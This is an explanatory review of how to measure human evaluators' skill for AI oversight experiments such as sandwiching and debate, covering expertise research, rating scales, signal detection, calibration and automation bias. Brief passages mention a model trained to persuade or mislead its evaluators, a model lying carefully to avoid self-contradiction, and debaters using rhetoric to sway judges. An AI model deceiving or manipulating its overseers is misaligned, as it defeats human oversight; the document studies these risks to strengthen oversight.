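Some fields have recognised experts who show little measurable skill. Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied successful intuition in fire commanders and other professionals. They expected to disagree, but their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets out two conditions they agreed on for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to make outcomes predictable, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition can be trusted.

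In one example of real skill, nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. By asking about particular cases, researchers identified the signs the nurses were using. Some of these hadn't appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then turned the signs into a training programme, which shows that even a skill that seems purely intuitive can sometimes be put into words.

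The opposite example comes from Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas almost always predicted outcomes such as academic success and reoffending more accurately, partly because clinicians are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, a formula fitted to each clinician's own earlier judgements was almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinician was.

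Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds of field. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied thinking had looked at fields such as physics, where the objects of study don't change as human behaviour does. By Shanteau's account, experts do best when they judge things rather than behaviour, when similar problems recur, when they receive feedback, and when they can break a problem into parts.

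Weather forecasting has several of these features. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that forecasts of temperature and rain or snow were highly accurate, and that accuracy varied much more between the two tasks than between forecasters. The predictability of the task was an excellent guide to accuracy. But the forecasters did only about as well as a simple regression formula, which shows that a formula can match experts even in a field where they are highly accurate.

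Long-range political forecasting has almost none of these features, because events seldom repeat and feedback takes years to arrive. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts as the standard example of expertise failing. In that study, specialists did little better than well-read outsiders. Tetlock later found that "superforecasters", who use structured methods and regularly check their accuracy, beat both ordinary experts and purely statistical approaches. But most of those forecasts were about events no more than about a year away, so they don't show that anyone can predict politics a decade ahead.

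Goldfarb and colleagues, whose company turns expert judgement into automated evaluators of AI, suggest that medical diagnosis, legal reasoning and intelligence analysis may all satisfy Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Intelligence analysis seems a doubtful case, because analysts may never learn whether they were right. The conditions also apply only to intuition, and some expert work doesn't depend on it. For example, a mathematician can check a proof line by line without having seen one like it.

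### Why a title isn't enough

Researchers who study professionals at work usually identify experts by asking colleagues who the experts are. Kahneman and Klein consider this good enough for many purposes, as long as the reputation reflects real results, such as fires that spread less when a particular captain is in charge. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, prefer to define expertise as superior performance that can be reproduced, because credentials and an expert-like way of reasoning don't guarantee superior performance. Atanasov (2023) similarly distinguishes experts chosen from their CVs from forecasters with a record of accuracy.

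Sandwiching experiments should test the experts as well as the non-experts. If the PhD students in a physics experiment are no better than many first-year students, there is no real skill gap, and a method that seems to raise non-experts to expert level has achieved very little. Experimenters should therefore prefer fields where they can demonstrate expert skill by checking experts' judgments against outcomes or another independent source of truth.

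This preference has a drawback, because experts tend to lose their lead over AI models first on tasks that are easy to score. People become experts where outcomes are predictable and feedback is plentiful, which is also where developers can train models most easily.

Fields with slow or expensive feedback offer a compromise. A doctor may learn the true diagnosis weeks later, from surgery or further tests, and a scientist may learn after a year whether an idea worked. Experts can learn from many such cases over a career, but a developer can't quickly generate millions of new ones. Experimenters can use old cases with known outcomes, as long as the model wasn't trained on them.

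### Three different gaps

The experiments on chess and physics suggest that an evaluator can fall short of an expert in three ways, which call for different kinds of help.

| Gap | What the evaluator can't do | How to detect it | What might close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Supply information that the answer depends on | Provide the information and measure the improvement | A quotation or a web search |
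| Representation | See which principle applies to a problem | Provide all the facts, then name the principle | A hint or explanation, if the evaluator can apply it |
| Practised perception | Recognise patterns learned from thousands of cases | Compare real and scrambled material under a short time limit | Years of practice, a list of signs to look for, or slow checking |

Researchers could estimate the size of each gap by adding help in stages. Suppose non-experts answer 40% of questions correctly unaided, 55% when given all the relevant facts, and 70% when also told the right principle, while experts answer 90%. Of the 50-point difference, 15 points would come from facts and 15 from representation. The remaining 20 would include practised perception, general ability and anything else the experts have. The order of the stages can change these figures, since naming a principle may be useless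 to someone who lacks the facts.

Experimenters could then choose several fields that differ in their main gap. Questions about obscure points of law mostly test facts, mechanics problems with misleading details test representation, and chess positions or medical scans test practised perception. Debate has helped most when the judge was missing a text that the debaters could quote, so it should work best on the law questions and worse in the other two fields. If it worked equally well in all three, that would be much better evidence for debate than three successes on questions of fact.

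### The gap facing an overseer of superhuman AI

Human experts overseeing superhuman AI would plausibly have all three gaps, though any claim about which they will face is conjecture. The gap in facts looks the easiest to close, because the system could quote its sources and experts could check them. The gap in representation may be harder to close, because a superhuman system might classify problems by principles that no human has formulated. Physicists would then be in the same position as the undergraduates who saw only slopes and discs. The system might also recognise patterns from far more cases than anyone could study in a lifetime.

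Unlike today's non-experts, experts would already have strong habits of thought about their field. The evidence from bridge players and accountants suggests that such habits could make an unfamiliar approach harder for them to accept than for a novice. Specialists working just outside their own field, such as neurologists judging a model's diagnoses of heart patients, might therefore be better stand-ins than non-experts. Another option is to have strong chess players oversee a program that plays under altered rules.

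Advanced systems may also continue to think in categories that people recognise. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) asked GPT-5 Thinking to sort 60 questions from old physics exams by how similar their solutions were, and it produced groups such as energy, momentum and circuits. These look more like an expert's categories than a novice's, but they also resemble chapter headings, and no people sorted the same questions for comparison. A model that learns mainly from human writing will probably keep human categories, but one that learns mainly by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did, is less likely to, so its overseers may face a larger gap in representation.

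## Measuring how skilled an evaluator is

Someone with no qualification in a subject may still know a lot about it. Bowman and colleagues discovered the two unusually high scorers in their 2022 experiment only because they had everyone take a test unaided. Without such a test, an experimenter doesn't know whether there is a skill gap or how large it is.

Researchers often identify experts only by professional rank or years of experience. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes a large review of eye-tracking research in which six of the eight radiology studies did this.

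### Degrees, reputation and self-rating

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) compared common signs of expertise with test results. They ran six workshops for 123 people in fields such as medicine, quarantine and ecology, ranging from near-beginners to people with decades of experience. After the participants briefly described their backgrounds to each other, each privately predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how well they and everyone else would do on a test. The test asked for estimates of five to ten quantities from their field.

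People's ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.85). In every workshop, people with more years of experience got higher ratings from their colleagues. But these ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop, before or after the group discussed the questions. Burgman and colleagues concluded that only a test can identify the accurate people.

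That is probably a little too strong, because each workshop had at most 25 people. The average of the six correlations from before the discussions, weighted towards larger workshops, is about 0.19 in favour of the highly rated people, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.37. Such short tests also measure accuracy imprecisely, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. Reputation may well help predict accuracy, but a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in scores.

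Among 76 participants in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, academic title, employer and age made no clear difference to accuracy. But participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

*Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* reports a test of research methods on which undergraduates scored 59%, while PhD students and postdoctoral researchers both scored 74%. Self-described experts scored 81% and self-described non-experts 66%, so self-rating was informative overall. But self-described non-experts with a first degree in a methods subject scored 86%, higher than the self-described experts from biology (83%) and psychology (79%). People may judge themselves against their own colleagues, which would make self-rating a poor way to compare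 evaluators from different fields.

A test can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2016) tested seven bumblebee experts and 40 other people. The experts could name about 21 species on average, and the others fewer than one. But when asked to judge whether pairs of field-guide illustrations showed the same species, experts and non-experts alike were right only 54–57% of the time. The experts said "don't know" more often. When they committed to an answer, they were right about 63% of the time, compared with at most 60% for the non-experts, but seven experts are too few to establish such a small difference. A quiz on species names would have greatly overstated the experts' advantage on the visual task. Researchers should therefore test evaluators on the kind of judgement that the experiment requires.

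### Consistency when there is no answer key

Testing accuracy requires an answer key. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, proposed a measure that doesn't, called the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index. They argued that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. The index divides discrimination between cases by inconsistency on repeated cases:

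CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Suppose two evaluators each rate three answers from 0 to 10, then rate them again some weeks later.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator X | 2, then 3 | 5, then 6 | 8, then 9 |
| Evaluator Y | 3, then 5 | 4, then 6 | 5, then 7 |

X's average ratings for the three answers are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and the overall average is 5.5. Discrimination is the sum of the squared distances of these averages from the overall average (9 + 0 + 9), multiplied by the two ratings per answer and divided by the number of answers minus one, which gives 18. Inconsistency is the sum of the squared distances of each rating from its answer's average (six times 0.25), divided by the number of repeated ratings (three), which gives 0.5. X's index is 18/0.5 = 36. The same steps give Y a discrimination of 2 and an inconsistency of 2, so Y's index is 1, which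 is typical of someone rating at random.

Now suppose X simply rated longer answers higher, and the shortest answer was the best. X's ranking is backwards, but the ratings are just as consistent, so the index is still 36.

The index tracks accuracy to some extent. When researchers tried it on tasks with known answers, it ranked 12 golfers in roughly the order of their putting accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.68). For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46.

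Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, show why consistency and accuracy can come apart. If a doctor has probability *P* of judging a case correctly on each occasion, the chance that two independent judgements differ is:

2*P*(1 − *P*)

This is 18% whether *P* is 0.9 or 0.1, so doctors will be as consistent on a case that nearly all of them get wrong as on one that nearly all of them get right.

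The researchers checked this with 102 radiologists who had read the same mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, and 13 physicians who had done the same with spine X-rays. The typical radiologist changed their verdict on 21% of the repeated cases, and the typical physician on 13%. Both groups changed their minds less, and were more confident, on cases where their colleagues agreed, whether or not the colleagues were right. The evidence was clearer for mammograms, but all the repeated mammograms came from women without cancer, so the results can show that radiologists consistently raise some false alarms, but not that they consistently miss some cancers.

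Agreement between people has the same weakness. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 experienced practitioners to predict which of two versions of a web page had done better in a trial with real visitors. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their predictions scored 0.53 for agreement with each other and about 0 for agreement with the real outcomes. Dooskin's company sells AI predictions of these trials, so it benefits if human experts look bad. But the paper also reports a bad result for the company's own AI panel, whose unanimous verdicts in one test matched an earlier run in all 31 overlapping cases but were no better than chance.

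Goldfarb and colleagues use practice cases to check how carefully candidates for their expert panels reason, rather than whether they give the expected answer. They then measure how well the panel members agree, which also doesn't show whether their answers are correct. In a sandwiching experiment, giving evaluators the same case more than once works best as a way to screen out those who answer inconsistently, with an answer key to check the rest.

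### Putting people and questions on one scale

A score of 70% means little without knowing how hard the questions were. The Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes as a foundation for analysing test responses, deals with this by giving each person a skill and each question a difficulty:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−(skill − difficulty)))

Here *P* is the chance of a correct answer. It is 50% when skill equals difficulty, 73% when skill is one unit higher and 88% when skill is two units higher. Researchers estimate all the skills and difficulties together from everyone's answers, so they can compare people who answered different sets of questions, as long as the sets overlap.

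The Elo formula, best known from chess, does the same for contests between two players:

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)/400))

*E* is the first player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two players' ratings. If the first player leads by 400 points, *E* is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. The curve is the same as Rasch's, but in different units: 400 Elo points equal about 2.3 Rasch units.

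Both formulas assume that a single number can describe a person's ability. The Rasch model assumes that everyone finds the same questions hard. On a test that is half law and half medicine, a lawyer might score 90% on the law questions and 40% on the medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. Both would score 65% overall, so the model would give them the same skill and wrongly predict that they are equally likely to answer any given question correctly.

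Elo assumes that advantages add up. If one debater is 200 points above a second, who is 200 above a third, the first should score 76% against the second and 91% against the third. But three debaters with different styles could beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no set of ratings would fit. The ratings are also relative, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating changes no predicted score. Some oversight studies describe the skill gap in Elo points, so they rely on these assumptions.

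Researchers can check the assumption that skill lies on a single scale by estimating it separately for each subject and comparing the results. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that users of the Rasch model treat a poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the ability they are trying to measure, rather than adjusting the model until it fits.

Another problem arises once people can use AI, because someone with no skill can simply copy its answer. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, account for this with a formula that psychologists first used for guessing on multiple-choice tests:

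*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*

*F* is the chance that the person succeeds through skill, *c* is the chance that copying the AI succeeds (the AI floor), and *P* = *F* + (1 − *F*)*c* is the chance that the person succeeds either way. The floor multiplies the information each question gives about the person's skill by 1 − *c*/*P*. Suppose the AI has a 75% chance of getting a question right and the person alone has a 50% chance. Then *P* is 87.5%, and the question gives only a seventh as much information as it would with no floor. An experimenter would need seven times as many questions for the same precision, so it is much more efficient to measure people's skill before giving them the AI.

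An extended version of the Rasch model also estimates how severe each rater is. Sachdeva and Boudol used it to compare AI models with people at rating hateful comments, where a more severe rater is less likely to call a given comment hateful. Across 33 models, those with higher scores on a general index of ability tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52). Replacing a model evaluator with a stronger one could therefore change the evaluator's severity as well as its skill.

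### Sensitivity and response bias

Two evaluators with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. Suppose evaluator A accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while evaluator B accepts 60% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, both evaluators are correct 75% of the time.

Signal-detection theory separates an evaluator's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) from a general readiness to say yes (response bias). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

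*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*))

Here *H* is the share of right answers the evaluator accepts, and *FA* is the share of wrong answers they accept. The function *z* converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Sensitivity is *d′*, and bias is *c* (not the AI floor above), which is negative for an evaluator who accepts answers readily and positive for a cautious one.

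| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.51 | +0.51 |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy if 95% of answers are right | 88.5% | 61.5% |
| Accuracy if 20% of answers are right | 66% | 84% |

A and B are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet A passes four times as many wrong answers. If developers trained a model on A's verdicts, they would reward wrong answers four times as often as they would with B's. B would reject many right answers, which wastes work, but it may be the better choice when a single wrong answer could do serious harm. Which of the two is more accurate also depends on the share of answers that are right, so an experimenter could make either one look better by changing that share.

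Real evaluators can be far more biased than A. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 spotted 96.2% of the AI-generated portraits but recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs as real. People got about 85% of each right. On a test with only AI-generated portraits, the model would have looked much better than the people.

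Training can shift bias without improving sensitivity, so researchers need to measure both. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course after which analysts' sensitivity had risen by 0.36. The shift in bias was small and could have been due to chance, even though the course showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which might have taught them simply to call everything AI-generated.

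A higher overall score may not mean that someone catches more errors. In *Don't overthink it*, a study of people checking business process diagrams, the best-performing experts did better than other participants on diagrams without errors, but they found real errors no more often than the weaker experts did.

### Calibration

An evaluator can also report how sure they are. A perfectly calibrated evaluator is right on 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Suppose an evaluator gets 35 of 50 verdicts right at 90% confidence and 30 of 50 right at 60% confidence. They are calibrated at 60% but overconfident at 90%, where only 70% of their verdicts are correct.

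Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful judgements. An evaluator who is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't show which verdicts to trust.

AISI asks whether developers could improve training by giving less weight to verdicts that raters are unsure of, or to raters who are poorly calibrated. Litvinova and colleagues' results give some support to using confidence. When a doctor had given two conflicting diagnoses, choosing the more confident one was more accurate than choosing at random. But the doctors' confidence tracked agreement among doctors rather than accuracy, so this method works only if most cases lead people to the right answer. A model trained to persuade its evaluators could produce cases that mislead nearly everyone. Calibration measured on ordinary questions might then be a poor guide to how far to trust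 a confident evaluator.

### Knowing a field and judging arguments about it

Doing a task and judging the result are different abilities. Many people can follow a proof they couldn't have written, and debate depends on this. Knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement. Peh and colleagues point out that someone may know that AI models make things up and still miss an invented fact in their own work.

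*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) tested whether the people who do best alone also do best with AI. It analysed answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person worked first alone, then with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. A statistical model that gave each person separate abilities for working alone and working with AI predicted the answers better than a model with a single ability. Even at the highest plausible correlation between the two abilities, solo ability left 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained.

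Ability with AI is not a pure measure of judgement, since it includes asking the model good questions. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed a second dataset, in which 1,621 people worked either alone or with fixed AI advice and no way to ask the AI questions. People with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. In some tasks, people with advice varied almost as much in how much they deferred to the AI as in how well they judged. Someone who defers a lot will score well with an accurate AI and badly with an inaccurate one, even though their skill is the same.

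The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the ability to discuss a field fluently without practising it *interactional expertise*. They contrast it with *contributory expertise*, the ability to do original work. According to Physics World's *spot the physicist*, contributory expertise requires know-how that researchers pick up from each other and not from the written literature. Collins and Evans's main example of interactional expertise is Collins himself. After long study of the scientists searching for gravitational waves, he could pass for an expert in conversation, but a review in American Scientist notes that he couldn't do the experiments or work through the mathematics.

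Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with imitation games, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and someone pretending to be one. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) reports that they began with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch, then tested whether Collins and others could pass as gravitational-wave physicists.

People with interactional expertise could be useful evaluators because they would be much less likely than a layperson to misunderstand the question, as happened in Irving and Askell's debate about P and BPP. But an imitation game measures whether someone talks like an expert, not whether they can tell a correct result from a false one. When Collins tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis on his own, he failed, and the attempt led to a heated argument with the physicists.

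Researchers could separate knowledge from judging skill by writing a fictional legal code that no participant has seen and asking people to judge arguments about it. Differences in accuracy then couldn't come from already knowing the law. They might still come from reading surface signs, since AISI notes that non-experts can judge whether to trust an expert from tone, confidence or crispness. A model could learn to imitate those signs, so both sides' arguments should be equally polished.

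### Finding and training superjudges

If judging is a separate skill, some people may be exceptionally good at it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose looking for these "superjudges", by analogy with Tetlock's superforecasters. The superforecasters stayed accurate for years, improved with practice and did better still in teams. Even brief training improved ordinary forecasters' results a year or two later.

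Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies the judge's ability. Above some threshold of ability, debate would correct the judge's mistakes, but below it the debaters would learn to exploit those mistakes. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and the threshold may differ from question to question. If they are right, experiments with average evaluators could make debate look useless even though it would work well with superjudges.

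Luck makes superjudges hard to identify. If 100 judges each have a 60% chance of being right on any question, and each answers 20 questions, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of them scores 85% or more. Researchers should retest the top scorers on new questions before calling them superjudges.

The retest should also cover new subjects, because overseers of superhuman AI will face unfamiliar arguments. Irving and Askell think that skill at weighing arguments might transfer between fields even though expertise often doesn't. Riedl and Weidmann's data can't show whether it does, since each person answered questions from only one subject.

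Researchers overseeing superhuman AI will not have an answer key for choosing judges. Irving and Askell suggest comparing a candidate's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who had more time, or of experts. Each of these comparisons could select people who share the same mistake, so researchers should first try them on questions with known answers.

### What a study should report

A study that calls its evaluators non-experts should report four measurements for each of them, not just group averages:

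- **Accuracy before assistance**, on the same kind of question as the main experiment, and for the experts as well. The difference is the skill gap.
- **Both error rates**, meaning the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected. Readers can then work out sensitivity and bias, and predict accuracy for a different mix of answers.
- **Calibration**, as the share of correct verdicts at each level of confidence.
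- **Repeat consistency**, from showing some cases again after a delay, with the wording or order changed so that people don't simply remember their earlier verdict.

These measurements need more questions than many experiments use. If an evaluator accepts 5 of 50 wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. A study that can't ask each person enough questions could estimate error rates for the whole group and use individual results only to find outliers, like the two high scorers in 2022.

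## How the errors of novices and experts differ

Two evaluators with the same error rates can still accept very different wrong answers. Sandwiching treats a non-expert as a weaker version of an expert. If so, both should find the same questions hard, as the Rasch model assumes. A method that prevents errors in one group should then prevent them in the other. But if novices make mistakes that experts avoid, and experts make mistakes of their own, a method that works for novices may only prevent errors that expert overseers would not make.

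### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether a surface feature could make a bad explanation look good. Participants read about a psychological finding and rated an explanation of it. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation gave a cause (people have trouble taking someone else's point of view), while the bad one only restated the result. Some versions of each also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

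The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts, who liked good explanations less when they included it. If novices were just less reliable experts, they wouldn't react in the opposite direction. But as Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* points out, the groups differed in more than expertise, and the effect was only about one point on a seven-point scale.

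In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the test online with 430 people at six levels of education, from no high-school diploma to working neuroscientists. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation again raised its ratings among people with little expertise and lowered them among experts. In the fitted model, the effect changes direction somewhere between a science degree and a PhD in neuroscience.

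However, the experts weren't significantly better at telling good explanations from bad ones. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, and some experienced researchers gave 2 or 3 points to a restatement. Ignoring a misleading cue and recognising a sound explanation therefore seem to be different skills. The study had only 84 people at the top two levels, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The experts in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) made a much clearer distinction, rating good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66.

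The effect on novices is probably real but small. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. A broader claim is that people prefer any explanation that mentions a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce this preference in three preregistered experiments. FORRT's atlas of replications records another failure in its entry *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*.

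Readers' existing beliefs also affect their judgments. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that people judged a neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with their beliefs, and criticised the identical study when it didn't. An experimenter can't assume that a cue will mislead non-experts, and needs to measure its effect on the people and questions in the experiment.

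### Whether weak evaluators know they are weak

Some oversight methods rely on evaluators knowing when a task is beyond their ability. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that unskilled people often don't. They gave students tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them to estimate how they ranked against others. The bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need much the same skill to recognise a right answer as to produce one.

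In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) describes the Dunning-Kruger effect as largely a statistical artifact, citing a 2002 critique by Krueger and Mueller. To see how an artifact could arise, suppose that self-estimates are unrelated to skill and everyone guesses that they are at the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average is actually the 12.5th percentile, will overestimate themselves by about 50 points, while the top quarter, at the 87.5th, will underestimate themselves by about 25. The least skilled will seem to have the least self-knowledge, even though no group knows more about its own skill than another.

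The artifact doesn't obviously explain another of Kruger and Dunning's results, that a short lesson in logic made the weakest students judge their earlier performance more accurately. Whatever the reason, the weakest students did overrate themselves, so an experimenter should distrust weak evaluators' confidence. But these results are poor evidence that novices have a blindness to their own errors that experts lack.

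### Wrong advice at three levels of experience

Radiology offers a more direct comparison, because researchers can give the same wrong advice to people with different amounts of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong.

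| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups looked equally good when the suggestion was right, since anyone could score well by copying it. When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones were right less than half the time. On this task, novices and experts seem to share a tendency to follow wrong suggestions, which is stronger in novices.

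In a smaller study, very experienced readers of brain scans showed no sign of being misled by an AI's false positives. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' ratings of the same 20 scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Each group had only three readers, so one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference.

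An evaluator who reads the evidence correctly may still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors who had put a breast scan in the right category changed their treatment recommendation to match a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. An oversight experiment that measures only whether an answer is correct would miss this error.

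Doctors can also trust good advice too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to obtain or accept much of what the model could have told them. The trial included no novices, so it can't show whether this undertrust grows with expertise, but a method designed only to make people more sceptical would make the undertrust worse.

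### Non-experts checking a model that is usually right

The oversight experiments in *Confirmation bias* examined deference in people without specialist knowledge. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, and the model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one of them. The model alone outscored the people using it.

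Participants chose the right answer in only 72 of those 192 cases (38%), while guessing would have given 50%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. Talking to the model therefore helped on most questions but left people worse than chance when the model was wrong, which is when oversight mattered.

Even the 72 successes overstate the participants' skill. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together useful information from several questions, or both. The remaining 12 included misclicks and one person who already knew the answer. A model that had consistent false beliefs or lied carefully would contradict itself less often.

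Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers, which reduced their deference to the model. Someone who started undecided would, on average, have become 74% sure of the model's answer after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. People who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned test found no significant benefit. Telling participants about a bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

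The second experiment gave non-experts much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For every question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. One group also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list included looking up the words for "cry" and "scream", which distinguished the two options.

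The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. Accepting every one of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, so the participants gained nothing from roughly 1,700 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Confirmation bias would produce this effect, because people who start from a plausible answer tend to search for support and accept any they find.

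Neither experiment included experts, so neither shows that deference is specific to novices. Experts may defer too, given that clinicians in the FindTheFlaws project recognised only 44% of a model's flawed medical answers.

### Rhetoric in debates

Debate should help with deference, because the evaluator always hears from an opponent. But surface features can still influence the verdict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) had AI debaters argue over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent character chosen because readers had often suspected them. Both debaters knew the story, and neither could invent facts. The human judges hadn't read it.

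The researchers wrote an ordinary debate for each story, then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques:

- **Anchoring** uses an early piece of information to frame what follows.
- **Verbosity** adds length and an extra supporting reason.
- **Fallacies** include straw men and false dilemmas.
- **Jargon** replaces plain words with technical or legal ones.

Each technique appeared on the guilty suspect's side and the innocent suspect's side, in two versions, which made 64 altered debates. There were also four ordinary debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

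Compared with an unaltered debate, altering one side's speeches with the techniques moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The difference between a side using the rhetoric and facing it is about twice as large. The side that spoke first won 67% of verdicts when its own speeches were altered and 50% when its opponent's were.

The study shows that the techniques worked as a collection, but no single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but each was based on a fraction of the judges, and the study found no evidence that the techniques differed in strength.

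The 8.6 points may overstate the effect of typical rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it. The figure also comes from only four stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, but this difference may not be due to speaking order. The order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the two in which the true side spoke first may have been easier.

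Only 30% of judges could say afterwards which side used the rhetoric. These judges chose that side less often than the others (48% against 63%). Recognising the technique may have protected them, but they were asked after giving their verdict, so some may have named whichever side they had just voted against. The written explanations were more useful. Judges who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Researchers could test whether telling judges to look for such evidence improves their accuracy, or whether better judges already look for it.

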